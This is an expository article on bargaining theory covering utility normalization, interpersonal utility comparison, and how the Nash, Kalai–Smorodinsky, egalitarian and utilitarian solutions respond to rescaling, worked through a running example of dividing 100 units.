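# Utility normalization and interpersonal comparison in bargaining between agents

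## Utility scales and bargaining problems

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how agents divide the gains from an agreement that each is free to refuse, such as a wage settlement between a firm and a union or a tariff agreement between two governments. The modern theory begins with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The paper represents each party by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and derives from those numbers the agreement that two rational parties should expect to reach.

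Each agent's utility function is enough to predict what that agent will choose. But its zero and unit are arbitrary, so the functions can't be used to determine whether one agent gains more from a deal than the other. Some methods for selecting an agreement don't need this comparison, and those that do have to get it from outside the utility functions.

### What a utility number records

Bargaining theorists mostly use the utility functions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

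Nash gives the example of a Mr. Smith who may receive a Buick, a Cadillac, or the result of a coin toss between them. Suppose Smith likes the Cadillac best and no car least, and is indifferent between getting the Buick for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of the Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car. If no car has utility 0 and the Cadillac has utility 1, the Buick must have utility 0.7, because that is the lottery's expected utility.

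The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. If "no car" is 50 and the Cadillac is 250, the Buick is 190, and Smith's ranking of lotteries over cars is unchanged. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because multiplying every lottery's expected utility by a and adding b doesn't change their order. No other changes are possible, because every function that represents Smith's preferences must place the Buick 70% of the way from "no car" to the Cadillac.

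So differences in utility do mean something within one person. The economist John Harsanyi gave the behavioural test, which Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, states for any two changes, from A to A′ and from B to B′. The first is the larger gain for an agent exactly when the agent prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. For Smith, going from no car to a Buick is a larger gain than going from a Buick to a Cadillac, and the evidence is that he takes a certain Buick over a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing. (Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such numbers merely express attitudes toward gambling and so have no place in ethics; Harsanyi disagreed. Bargaining theory can use the numbers as a description of choice whichever of them was right.)

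Lotteries cannot be used to compare one person's utility with another's. If Smith chose between a car for himself and a car for his neighbour, his choice would reveal only how much he cares about his neighbour, not which of them gets more out of a car.

The utilities in Nash's worked example are easy to misread as showing that one bargainer gained more than the other. Bill and Jack barter small goods, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but Nash notes that these utility functions are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would raise his gain to 50 without changing the goods exchanged or the choices either man would make in any situation. The claim that Bill gained more than Jack is therefore neither true nor false without a reason for measuring their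 utilities in one particular pair of units.

### Levels, gains, or no comparison

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one agent's utility level or gain is larger than, equal to or smaller than another's. In Harsanyi's example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert decides which friend would enjoy it most. This requires comparing the friends' gains, but not knowing which friend is happier overall. Helping whichever friend is worst off would instead require comparing their levels.

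Comparing gains between people requires a common unit of utility, and comparing levels also requires a common zero. Harsanyi gave a short argument that, for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, comparability of levels implies comparability of gains. Suppose Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and that after some change in each life they are equally well off again. Then Ann's gain equals Ben's. Since each person's gains are already comparable with that person's other gains, this one equality makes all of Ann's gains comparable with all of Ben's.

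The remaining position is to make no interpersonal comparisons. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, present this as a common principle of economics. In their example, Sarah can compare a vacation in France with one in Alaska, but the claim that she gets more utility from France than Piotr does is meaningless. Harsanyi thought economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. In his view, people make such comparisons constantly, and their frequent errors do not make the comparisons meaningless. The disagreement matters less for bargaining theory than one might expect, because theorists can identify which comparisons each proposed solution uses.

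### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs the agents can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, the pair of utilities they get if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs every agent's consent, while any agent can bring about disagreement alone.

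Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex and compact. Convexity means that the straight line between any two feasible points is itself feasible, and it holds because the agents can agree on a lottery between two agreements, whose expected utilities lie on that line. Compactness means that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so that a "best" point exists to be found. (Agents with unbounded utilities can break this assumption.)

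The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs from which neither agent can gain without the other losing. Nearly all proposed solutions lie on it, since at any other feasible pair one agent could do better without hurting the other.

A problem in this form leaves out the physical facts of the negotiation. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same answer, even if one concerns wages and the other fishing rights. Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked the theory on this point. The omission also makes the utility scale very important, because any comparison between the agents has to enter through their utilities.

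### Five solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns an agreement to every bargaining problem. Nash read it as a prediction of what rational parties will do, but it can also be read as advice to an arbitrator. In the formulas below, u₁ and u₂ are the agents' utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at disagreement. The best outcomes m₁ and m₂ are the highest utilities each could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at disagreement.

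| Solution | Formula | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximize (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | none |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | on the frontier, (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | none |
| Egalitarian | on the frontier, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ | gains |
| Utilitarian | maximize u₁ + u₂ | gains |
| Relative utilitarian | maximize (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | none from outside; the rule sets each agent's full range equal to 1 |

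The second solution is named after Kalai and Smorodinsky. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps three of the four axioms, or conditions on a solution, from which Nash derived his own, replaces the fourth, and shows that exactly one solution satisfies the new set. That solution gives every agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution gives every agent the same gain, and the utilitarian solution maximizes total utility, however it is divided. Because the utilitarian formula does not include the disagreement point, it can leave an agent worse off than walking away. Kıbrıs mentions the usual fix, which is to consider only agreements that both agents find at least as good as disagreement.

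None of the five solutions compares utility levels between agents. Adding 1,000 to one agent's utility everywhere, including at the disagreement point, leaves every difference u − d and m − d unchanged. It raises the utilitarian sum equally for all agreements, so the utilitarian choice doesn't change either. The solutions differ in whether they compare units of utility between agents, and Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this difference to two views of what the numbers are. On one view, they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which cannot be meaningfully compared between agents, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit this view. On the other, they measure something concrete on a fixed common scale, such as willingness to pay, so it makes sense to equate or add them, as the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions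 do.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defines the relative utilitarian solution as the outcome with the highest sum of utilities after normalization, which fixes the zero and unit of each agent's utility function. Here disagreement becomes 0 and the agent's best outcome becomes 1. Like the utilitarian solution, this one adds the gains of different agents, but it needs no outside information about the unit because the normalization takes one from the bargaining problem itself. One could describe the same calculation as avoiding interpersonal comparison, or as making a comparison by stipulating that moving any agent from disagreement to its best outcome counts exactly as much as moving any other. Peitler keeps the plain utilitarian sum for cases in which utilities have absolute meaning, and his example is again willingness to pay.

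### Two kinds of invariance

A bargaining solution is scale invariant if it chooses the same agreement when any agent's utility is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give a tariff of 1/2.

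The Union's utility can also be written as 2(1 − t), which represents the same preferences over tariffs and over lotteries on tariffs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions remain at 1/2, for reasons derived in the next section. The egalitarian solution moves to 2/3, where 2(1 − t) = t, which is worse for the Union. Under the utilitarian solution, all tariffs tied before the change because each gave a total utility of 1. The total is now 2 − t, so the solution is a tariff of 0, the Union's best outcome. Larger utility numbers therefore don't always give an agent a better deal. Under the relative utilitarian solution, all tariffs still tie, because dividing the Union's utility by its maximum removes the factor of 2.

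Ordinal invariance is a stricter condition, which requires the chosen agreement to stay the same under any order-preserving change to any agent's utility, including nonlinear changes. Neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies it. If the candidate's utility in the original tariff problem changes from t to the cube root of t, the candidate still prefers higher tariffs to lower ones, but the Nash solution falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.32.

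Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, this is not a defect. A candidate with utility t is indifferent between a certain tariff and any lottery with the same average, while a candidate whose utility is the cube root of t will accept a much lower tariff to avoid the risk. The two rank certain outcomes the same way, but a theory that takes attitudes to risk into account may treat them differently. Ordinal invariance becomes the natural requirement only when nothing but the rankings is known. As Kıbrıs notes, every ordinally invariant solution is also scale-invariant. The converse is false, since the Nash solution is scale-invariant but not ordinally invariant.

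### The running example

The methods can be compared on one problem. Two agents can divide 100 units of a resource, x to the first and y to the second, with x + y = 100. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The first, the linear agent, has utility x, and the second, the square-root agent, has utility √y, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

The two agents differ in how they treat risk. The linear agent values a coin toss between all 100 units and none the same as 50 units for certain. The square-root agent values it the same as 25 units for certain, because √25 = 5 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √100 = 10. The square root describes this attitude to risk, which stays the same whatever unit utility is measured in.

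With the linear agent's utility on the horizontal axis (0 to 100) and the square-root agent's on the vertical axis (0 to 10), the frontier starts at (0, 10), where the square-root agent has everything. It falls gently at first, and the square-root agent loses only one point of utility, from 10 to 9, when the first 19 units pass to the linear agent. The frontier then steepens, passing through (64, 6) and (75, 5), and becomes vertical at (100, 0). The curve bulges outward throughout. A coin toss between the two extremes gives expected utilities of (50, 5), which lies well inside the frontier, because a guaranteed 75–25 split gives the linear agent 75 and the square-root agent the same 5.

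In this picture the linear agent's axis is ten times as long as the other, but the difference has no meaning, because 10√y describes the same agent as √y and would make the axes equally long. The choice of multiplier determines which agent appears to gain more from the 75–25 split. The linear agent gains 75, while the square-root agent gains 5 with √y, 50 with 10√y, and 500 with 100√y.

In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the difficulty as the lack of any "outside thing" that both people could measure in order to relate their units. Starting from that remark, Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable precisely when a common unit exists for all of them. They also find that several common units may exist, and that adding up utilities in different units will generally rank the options differently. The remaining questions are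 where a common unit for the linear and the square-root agent could come from, what would justify it, and what the two agents can still settle without one.

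## How the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions cancel the scale

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions remove the scale of utility in different ways, so they divide the 100 units differently. The Nash solution multiplies the agents' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each agent's gain by the largest gain that agent could get.

### Why the Nash product ignores the unit

Disagreement leaves both agents with utility 0, so the Nash product for a split (x, y) is x√y. With y = 100 − x, the derivative of this product is zero where x = 2(100 − x). The linear agent therefore gets 66.7 units and the square-root agent 33.3.

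Now suppose someone writes the square-root agent's utility as 100√y.

| Split (linear–square-root) | Product with √y | Product with 100√y |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 353.6 | 35,355 |
| 61.8–38.2 | 382.0 | 38,197 |
| 66.7–33.3 | 384.9 | 38,490 |
| 75–25 | 375.0 | 37,500 |

Every product is now 100 times what it was, so the split with the largest product is the same as before. The same holds for any positive constant c, because multiplying one agent's gains by c multiplies every product by c. The utilitarian solution depends on the unit because it maximizes a sum, and x + 100√y is not a multiple of x + √y.

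Freixas and colleagues describe the same fact geometrically. The Nash point is the upper right corner of the largest rectangle that fits under the frontier with its opposite corner at the disagreement point. Stretching one axis multiplies the area of every such rectangle by the same factor, so the largest one stays the largest. The egalitarian solution uses a square instead, which stops being square when one axis is stretched.

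The Nash solution can also be found by comparing percentage changes. At a 50–50 split, transferring one unit to the linear agent raises its utility by 2% and lowers the square-root agent's by about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. At 66.7–33.3, the same transfer raises one utility by 1.5% and lowers the other by about 1.5%, so the product is at its maximum. Changing the scale on which an agent's utility gain is measured leaves these percentages the same, so it doesn't change the solution.

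A scale-invariant rule can count the two percentages unequally. Raising the square-root agent's gain to the power of 2 before multiplying gives the product xy, whose maximum is at 50–50. Multiplying that agent's utility by 100 now multiplies every product by 10,000, so the maximum stays at 50–50. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) explain in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* that a scale-invariant rule that is also efficient, continuous and consistent in its choices must maximize a product of gains raised to fixed powers. A separate requirement to treat the agents alike makes the powers equal. Economists often interpret unequal powers as differences in bargaining power, so choosing them means judging the agents' positions in the negotiation, which requires no common unit of utility.

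### Dividing by the largest possible gain

The linear agent's largest possible gain is 100 and the square-root agent's is √100 = 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction f of its maximum, so x = 100f and √y = 10f, which means y = 100f². Since the amounts must add up to 100, f + f² = 1 and f is about 0.618. The linear agent gets 61.8 units and the square-root agent 38.2.

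If the square-root agent's utility is 100√y, its largest possible gain is 1,000. At 38.2 units its gain is 618, which is again 61.8% of the maximum. The factor of 100 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Any such factor cancels separately for each agent, before the rule sets the two fractions equal.

The square-root agent does better here than under the Nash solution because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on how far the frontier extends along each axis, while the Nash solution depends on how steep it is near the agreement. Nalebuff illustrates the difference in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* with an example in which Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, Abe wants only two thirds, and each has utility proportional to the amount eaten up to that point. The Nash solution gives each of them half a serving,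 as it would if Abe wanted more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 60% of what they want, so Abe gets 0.4 of the serving and Bea gets 0.6.

When agents receive equal fractions of their maximum gains, they also give up equal fractions, measured from each agent's best outcome. Without normalization, equal gains and equal sacrifices can favor opposite sides. Nalebuff recounts a negotiation over how to share a $5 million saving between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that because money mattered less to it, this split would give both sides about the same gain in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a partner who cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million, and that the sacrifices would then be equal. If each side's utility is linear in dollars, rescaling both utilities to run from 0 to 1 removes the disagreement,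 because equal gains and equal sacrifices then both give each side $2.5 million. The Nash solution gives the same split.

### The weights inside the Nash solution

Although the Nash solution needs no common unit as an input, one can read a pair of weights off its output. At the solution the linear agent gains 66.7 and the square-root agent gains √33.3 = 5.77. Take 1 divided by each gain as that agent's weight and add up the weighted utilities:

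x/66.7 + √y/5.77

At the Nash split, each weighted gain equals 1 and the sum is 2. The sum is 1.975 at 50–50 and 1.991 at 75–25, and no other split reaches 2. So the Nash split is the utilitarian choice under these weights. It is also the egalitarian choice, because the two weighted gains are equal.

This holds for every bargaining problem with a convex feasible set. If some feasible point had a weighted sum above 2, convexity would let the agents move a small step from the Nash point towards it. The percentage changes in their gains would add to more than zero, so the product would rise, which is impossible at its maximum. Conversely, suppose both weighted gains equal 1 at some feasible point, and no feasible point has a weighted sum above 2. Two positive numbers that add to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so no feasible point has a larger product of weighted gains. That product is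 the Nash product times a constant, so the point is the Nash solution.

The ratio of the weights is 66.7/5.77 = 11.55, so in the weighted sum one point of the square-root agent's utility counts as much as 11.55 points of the linear agent's. This is also the slope of the frontier at the Nash point, where giving the square-root agent one more point lowers the linear agent's utility by about 11.55 points. Rescaling the square-root agent's utility to 100√y raises its gain to 577 and lowers its weight to 1/577, so its weighted gain is still 1. The weights cancel any change of unit, which is another way to see why the solution is scale-invariant.

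Nash's own derivation uses the same rescaling, as Nalebuff explains. In the running example, the line that touches the frontier at the Nash point meets the axes at 133.3 and 11.55, and the Nash point is exactly halfway along it. If each utility is rescaled so that the line meets both axes at 1, the triangle under the line looks the same from either agent's side. Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal gains in such a problem, here (1/2, 1/2). The actual feasible set is smaller than the triangle but contains this point. Under another axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing options the agents would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged, so (1/2, 1/2) is also the solution of the actual problem.

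### Shapley's principle

Harsanyi had found the rescaling by 1959. Lloyd Shapley then used rescaling to define a solution for games with any number of players in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley 1967), a conference paper published in 1969. Under his definition, an outcome is acceptable only if some set of scaling factors makes it both equitable, meaning it shares the gains fairly, and efficient, meaning it maximizes their total. With two bargainers, this principle selects the Nash solution.

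Shapley's method solves for the weights and the outcome together, rather than starting from a common unit. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, notes that Shapley thought of the weights as rates of transfer between utilities, like exchange rates between currencies, and asks whether a society could find them by trial and error. In Matveenko's procedure, the society starts with some exchange rate and finds the split at which gains are equal at that rate. It then takes the slope of the frontier at that split as the new rate and repeats.

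In the running example, counting one point of either agent's utility as equal to one point of the other's gives the square-root agent 90.5 units. At that point, the frontier trades 19 points of linear utility for one point of square-root utility. Equalizing gains at that rate gives the square-root agent 18.4 units, and the following rounds give 43.5, 29.0 and 35.7, approaching the Nash solution's 33.3. Starting from a different unit would change the early rounds but not the limit. However, Matveenko shows that for frontiers of the form ax^p + by^p = C in the two utilities, the procedure converges only if p is below 2. On more sharply curved frontiers, the procedure moves away from the Nash point. The right weights still exist in those cases, but the procedure doesn't find them.

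### Between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions

In the running example, rescaling an agent's utility changes the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions but not the Nash solution. The table gives the number of units the square-root agent receives.

| Square-root agent's utility | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y | 0.25 | 90.5 | 33.3 |
| 10√y | 25 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| 11.55√y | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
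| 100√y | 100 | 1.0 | 33.3 |

As the multiplier grows, the utilitarian solution gives the square-root agent more, because its gains add more to the total. The egalitarian solution gives it less, because it needs fewer units to match the other agent's gain. The two cross at the Nash split, so with two agents the Nash solution always lies between them. (With 10√y, both utilities run from 0 to 100. The egalitarian solution then coincides with Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the utilitarian one with relative utilitarianism.)

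Rachmilevitch's 2012 paper includes the result that the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule for two agents that always gives each at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. If the equal-sacrifice payoff replaces the utilitarian one, the only such rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. So each solution, though it makes no interpersonal comparisons, is the only scale-invariant compromise of this kind between two rules that do.

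Theorists disagree about whether the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian solution. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution: Sometimes More Utilitarian, Sometimes More Egalitarian*, Rachmilevitch (2023) proposes a test based on each agent's marginal utility divided by its utility, a ratio that the Nash solution makes equal for both agents. When they divide a pie of size 1, the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian one if the ratio is below 1 and closer to the egalitarian one if it is above 1. Treating the 100 units as one pie gives a ratio of 1.5, which is on the egalitarian side. But marginal utility is a rate per unit of resource, so counting the same pie as 100 units gives 0.015, which is on the utilitarian side. The test's result therefore doesn't depend on the utility scales, but it does depend on the unit of the resource.

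With three agents, the Nash solution need not be a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. In an example adapted from Rachmilevitch, three agents divide one unit of a good that is worth 6 per unit to the first, 3 to the second and 1 to the third. The second agent gets utility 0 from the utilitarian solution, 2/3 from the egalitarian solution and 1 from the Nash solution.

### Hidden comparison or by-product

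One can take the weights as evidence that the Nash solution compares the agents after all, because anyone who recommends the 66.7–33.3 split acts as if 66.7 points for the linear agent and 5.77 points for the square-root agent were equal gains. Shapley accepted a version of this view and thought interpersonal comparison belonged in bargaining theory. *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), the reprint of his paper, opens by calling it a "nonbasic, derivative concept" with an important and sometimes hidden role in the theory.

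The other reading is that the weights only describe the frontier at the point the rule has already selected. Changing the amount to be divided supports this reading. If the same two agents divide 400 units, the Nash solution gives them 266.7 and 133.3, with utility gains of 266.7 and 11.55. The exchange rate doubles from 11.55 to 23.1, although neither agent's preferences have changed. How much a point of one agent's utility is worth compared with a point of the other's should not depend on how much of the resource there is to divide.

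This makes the weights a poor guide to who benefits more, just as two goods can have the same price without giving their buyers the same enjoyment. If the Nash solution is a prediction of what bargainers will do, it is enough to treat the weights as a by-product. But an arbitrator who defends the split as fair because it equalizes the gains must explain why 11.55 is the right exchange rate. The frontier shows only that these two agents can trade utility at that rate at that point.

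## What a scale-invariant solution cannot take into account

If an agent's utility numbers become 100 times larger, the unit may be smaller, or the agent may really have 100 times as much to gain. The numbers are the same either way, so a scale-invariant solution has to treat the two cases alike, which makes it insensitive to the stakes. Scale invariance also limits what the solution can guarantee when the agents' options improve, or when they can choose whether to settle before or after some uncertainty resolves.

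### The size of the stakes

Suppose two agents bargain over a single dose of a medicine, and neither gets it if they fail to agree. They can't split the dose, but they can agree on a lottery for it. If it would cure the same headache in either of them, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a fair coin toss. (Peitler objects to the coin toss in such cases because a rational arbitrator could not strictly prefer a lottery to both of its possible results.)

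Now suppose the dose would save the second agent's sight, and that this is worth 100 cured headaches in some common unit. The corner at (0, 1) moves to (0, 100). Multiplying the second agent's utility by 100 produces the same change, so both solutions still recommend a fair coin toss.

The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions do respond to the change, but in opposite directions, so a solution that takes the stakes into account doesn't necessarily help the agent who has more at stake. The utilitarian solution gives the dose to the second agent, because 100 is more than 1. The egalitarian solution equalizes expected gains, so it gives the first agent the dose with probability 100/101 and leaves the second agent a chance of about 1%.

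One reply is that a solution meant to reflect bargaining power, rather than need, should ignore the stakes. Suppose the first agent offers the second a 30% chance of the dose, and the second considers holding out for 50% at the risk that the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 60% of the time, since 60% of 50 is 30. The threshold is the same whether the dose would cure a headache or save the agent's sight, because the value of the dose multiplies both sides of the comparison. So how much the second agent needs the dose doesn't change which risks it will take, and the first agent has no reason to expect greater need to make it give in sooner or later. Laboratory experiments can test whether people actually bargain this way.

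This reply works for a prediction, and for an arbitrator who wants to imitate what the parties would have agreed to on their own. It doesn't help an arbitrator who wants the dose to go where it does the most good. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, similarly argues that scale invariance becomes questionable once someone supplies a welfare function from outside the bargaining problem. Nakamura replaces it with a weaker condition, homogeneity, under which multiplying every agent's utility by the same number leaves the agreement unchanged, but multiplying only one agent's may change it.

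The stakes can also affect the bargain if the agents have something else to trade. Suppose the dose is worth $1 to the first agent and $100 to the second, both have utility linear in money, and the second agent can pay. The agents can create $100 of value by giving the dose to the second agent, and the Nash solution splits it equally, so the second agent gets the dose and pays $50. The dose goes to the agent who values it more without any comparison of utilities, although that agent has to pay the other because of its greater need.

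### When the options improve

In 1975 Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the Nash solution because an agent can lose when the feasible set grows. Suppose disagreement gives both agents 0 and the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75). The Nash solution gives each agent 0.75. If the set grows so that its corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7), the second agent can get at least as much as before for any given utility of the first. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second agent's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, draw a similar pair of sets, in which the second player's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

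The new slope of the frontier causes this. In the larger set, the second agent gives up only 0.3 points for each point the first agent gains. Moving from equal utilities of 0.77 to (1, 0.7) raises the first agent's utility by 30% and lowers the second's by 9%, so the product of their utilities rises.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids the problem in this case. Each agent's largest possible gain is 1 in both sets, so the solution gives the agents equal utilities in both, and each utility rises from 0.75 to 0.77. The solution satisfies individual monotonicity, which means that an agent never loses when the set grows but the other agent's largest possible gain stays the same.

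Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an agent can lose when the other's best outcome improves. Suppose two firms share a laboratory and the feasible set is the unit square, so each can get 1 without reducing what the other gets. The solution is (1, 1). Then someone discovers a use for the laboratory that would give the first firm 2 and the second nothing, and the set now has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first firm's largest possible gain is now twice the second's, so the solution gives it twice as much and moves to (4/3, 2/3). The second firm loses a third of its utility because of an option that the solution doesn't select. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1).

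These losses can't occur in the running example, which has only one good. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) reports that when two agents divide a single good under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, neither gets less if the supply grows. This isn't guaranteed with two or more goods, and most negotiations cover several issues.

No scale-invariant solution can avoid all such losses if it treats the agents symmetrically and never picks an agreement that both could improve on. In the unit square, such a solution must choose (1, 1). Doubling the first agent's utility turns the square into a rectangle in which the solution must be (2, 1), and doubling the second agent's utility instead gives (1, 2). The set with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2) contains both rectangles. If nobody may lose from an enlargement, each agent must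 get at least 2 in this set, but (2, 2) isn't feasible. An asymmetric solution can avoid such losses, though not in an attractive way. Kıbrıs notes that dictatorship, which gives one agent as much as possible and leaves the others at their disagreement utilities, is scale invariant and avoids such losses.

### Kalai's theorem

Ehud Kalai identified the solutions that do avoid these losses in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1977). For two agents, the theorem concerns solutions that satisfy these conditions:

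- Weak Pareto optimality: no feasible agreement gives both agents more.
- Strict gains: both agents get more than at disagreement.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to an agent's utility everywhere doesn't change the agreement.
- Homogeneity: multiplying both agents' utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- Monotonicity: if the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same, neither agent's utility falls.

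The theorem states that every such solution is proportional. This means that there are two positive numbers p₁ and p₂, the same for all bargaining problems, such that the agents' gains are always in the ratio p₁ : p₂ and are as large as that ratio allows. Adding symmetry makes the ratio 1 : 1, which is the egalitarian solution. (Kalai also assumed continuity, meaning that small changes in the feasible set produce small changes in the outcome. Carvalho, in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, derives it as a corollary when the frontier has no horizontal or vertical stretches, as in the sketch below.)

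The proof compares an arbitrary problem with a simple one. It puts the disagreement point at (0, 0) and starts with the triangle whose other corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The solution picks some point (p₁, p₂) on the triangle's slanted side, with both coordinates positive. By homogeneity, it picks (tp₁, tp₂) in a triangle t times as large.

For any feasible set S, let x = (tp₁, tp₂) be the point where the line from (0, 0) through (p₁, p₂) meets the frontier of S. Let C be a set with corners at (0, 0), at x, and on each axis slightly further out than x. If the corners on the axes are close enough to x's coordinates, C lies inside both S and the triangle of size t.

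C lies inside the triangle, so by monotonicity the solution of C gives neither agent more than x does. At every other point of C that gives neither agent more than x does, both agents could do better, so the solution of C is x. C also lies inside S, so the solution of S gives neither agent less than x does. Since x is on the frontier of S, the solution of S is also x. The gains are therefore in the ratio p₁ : p₂ in every problem.

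A fixed ratio works as an exchange rate between the agents' utilities. If p₁ : p₂ is 10 : 1, the solution always treats ten points for the first agent as equivalent to one point for the second, so it is the egalitarian solution in rescaled units. The weights inside the Nash solution come from each problem separately, and in the running example they changed when the amount to divide went from 100 to 400. The theorem shows that monotonicity requires a rate that holds across problems, but not which rate is correct.

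*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the result to games in which smaller groups of players can also cooperate. In these games too, any monotonic solution that satisfies some weak axioms equalizes the players' compensation in interpersonally compared utilities.

### Bargaining in stages

Kalai reached the same conclusion from a condition on procedure called step-by-step negotiation. If the agents first settle a smaller problem and then use the result as the disagreement point for the full one, the final outcome must be the same as if they had settled the full problem at once.

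This condition implies monotonicity. No agent accepts less in the second stage than it got in the first, so none can end up worse off in the full problem than in the smaller one.

The Nash solution violates the condition even in the running example. If the agents first divide 50 units, the linear agent gets 33.3 and the square-root agent 16.7. With those amounts as the new disagreement point, the Nash solution for all 100 units gives the square-root agent 39.3, compared with 33.3 when they bargain once. The square-root agent does better because, with 16.7 units already secured, it has less utility to lose if they fail to agree on the rest. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, its share rises from 38.2 to 42.2. With many tiny stages, each agent's utility is almost linear within a stage, so the Nash solution splits each stage almost equally and the total approaches 50–50. The agents would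 therefore disagree about how to stage the bargaining. The egalitarian solution avoids this disagreement because equal gains in each stage add up to equal gains overall.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, finds another condition with the same consequence. Agents may be waiting to learn whether extra options will become available, while the talks could break down in the meantime. An interim contract could improve both agents' positions in case of a breakdown, but one of them might refuse to sign it if it also affected the final agreement. Rachmilevitch requires that there always be a contract that improves both positions and leaves the final agreement unchanged. Only the proportional solutions satisfy this requirement together with individual rationality, translation invariance and continuity. They meet it because the agents can take a small part of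 their gains early in the fixed ratio, which keeps them on the same line to the final agreement.

### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Interim contracts protect the agents while they wait, but the agents might instead settle everything in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two problems they face. If it lands heads, each can get 1 without reducing what the other gets. If it lands tails, they bargain over an item worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and they can agree on a lottery for it.

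If they wait, the Nash solution gives them (1, 1) after heads and (2, 0.5) after tails, so their expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.75. If they agree in advance, they choose a plan for both outcomes, and the Nash solution maximizes the product of their expected gains. The best plan still gives each of them 1 after heads, but after tails the first agent gets the item with probability 7/8. Their expected utilities are then 2.25 and 0.56, so the first agent prefers to agree in advance and the second prefers to wait. The plan favors the first agent because the Nash solution weighs gains and losses as percentages. The second agent is sure of 1 after heads, so a loss after tails is a smaller percentage of its expected gain than it would be if they bargained after the coin toss.

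| Solution | Expected utilities if they wait | If they agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.5 and 0.75 | 2.25 and 0.56 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.5 and 0.75 | 1.73 and 0.69 |
| Egalitarian | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Utilitarian | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |

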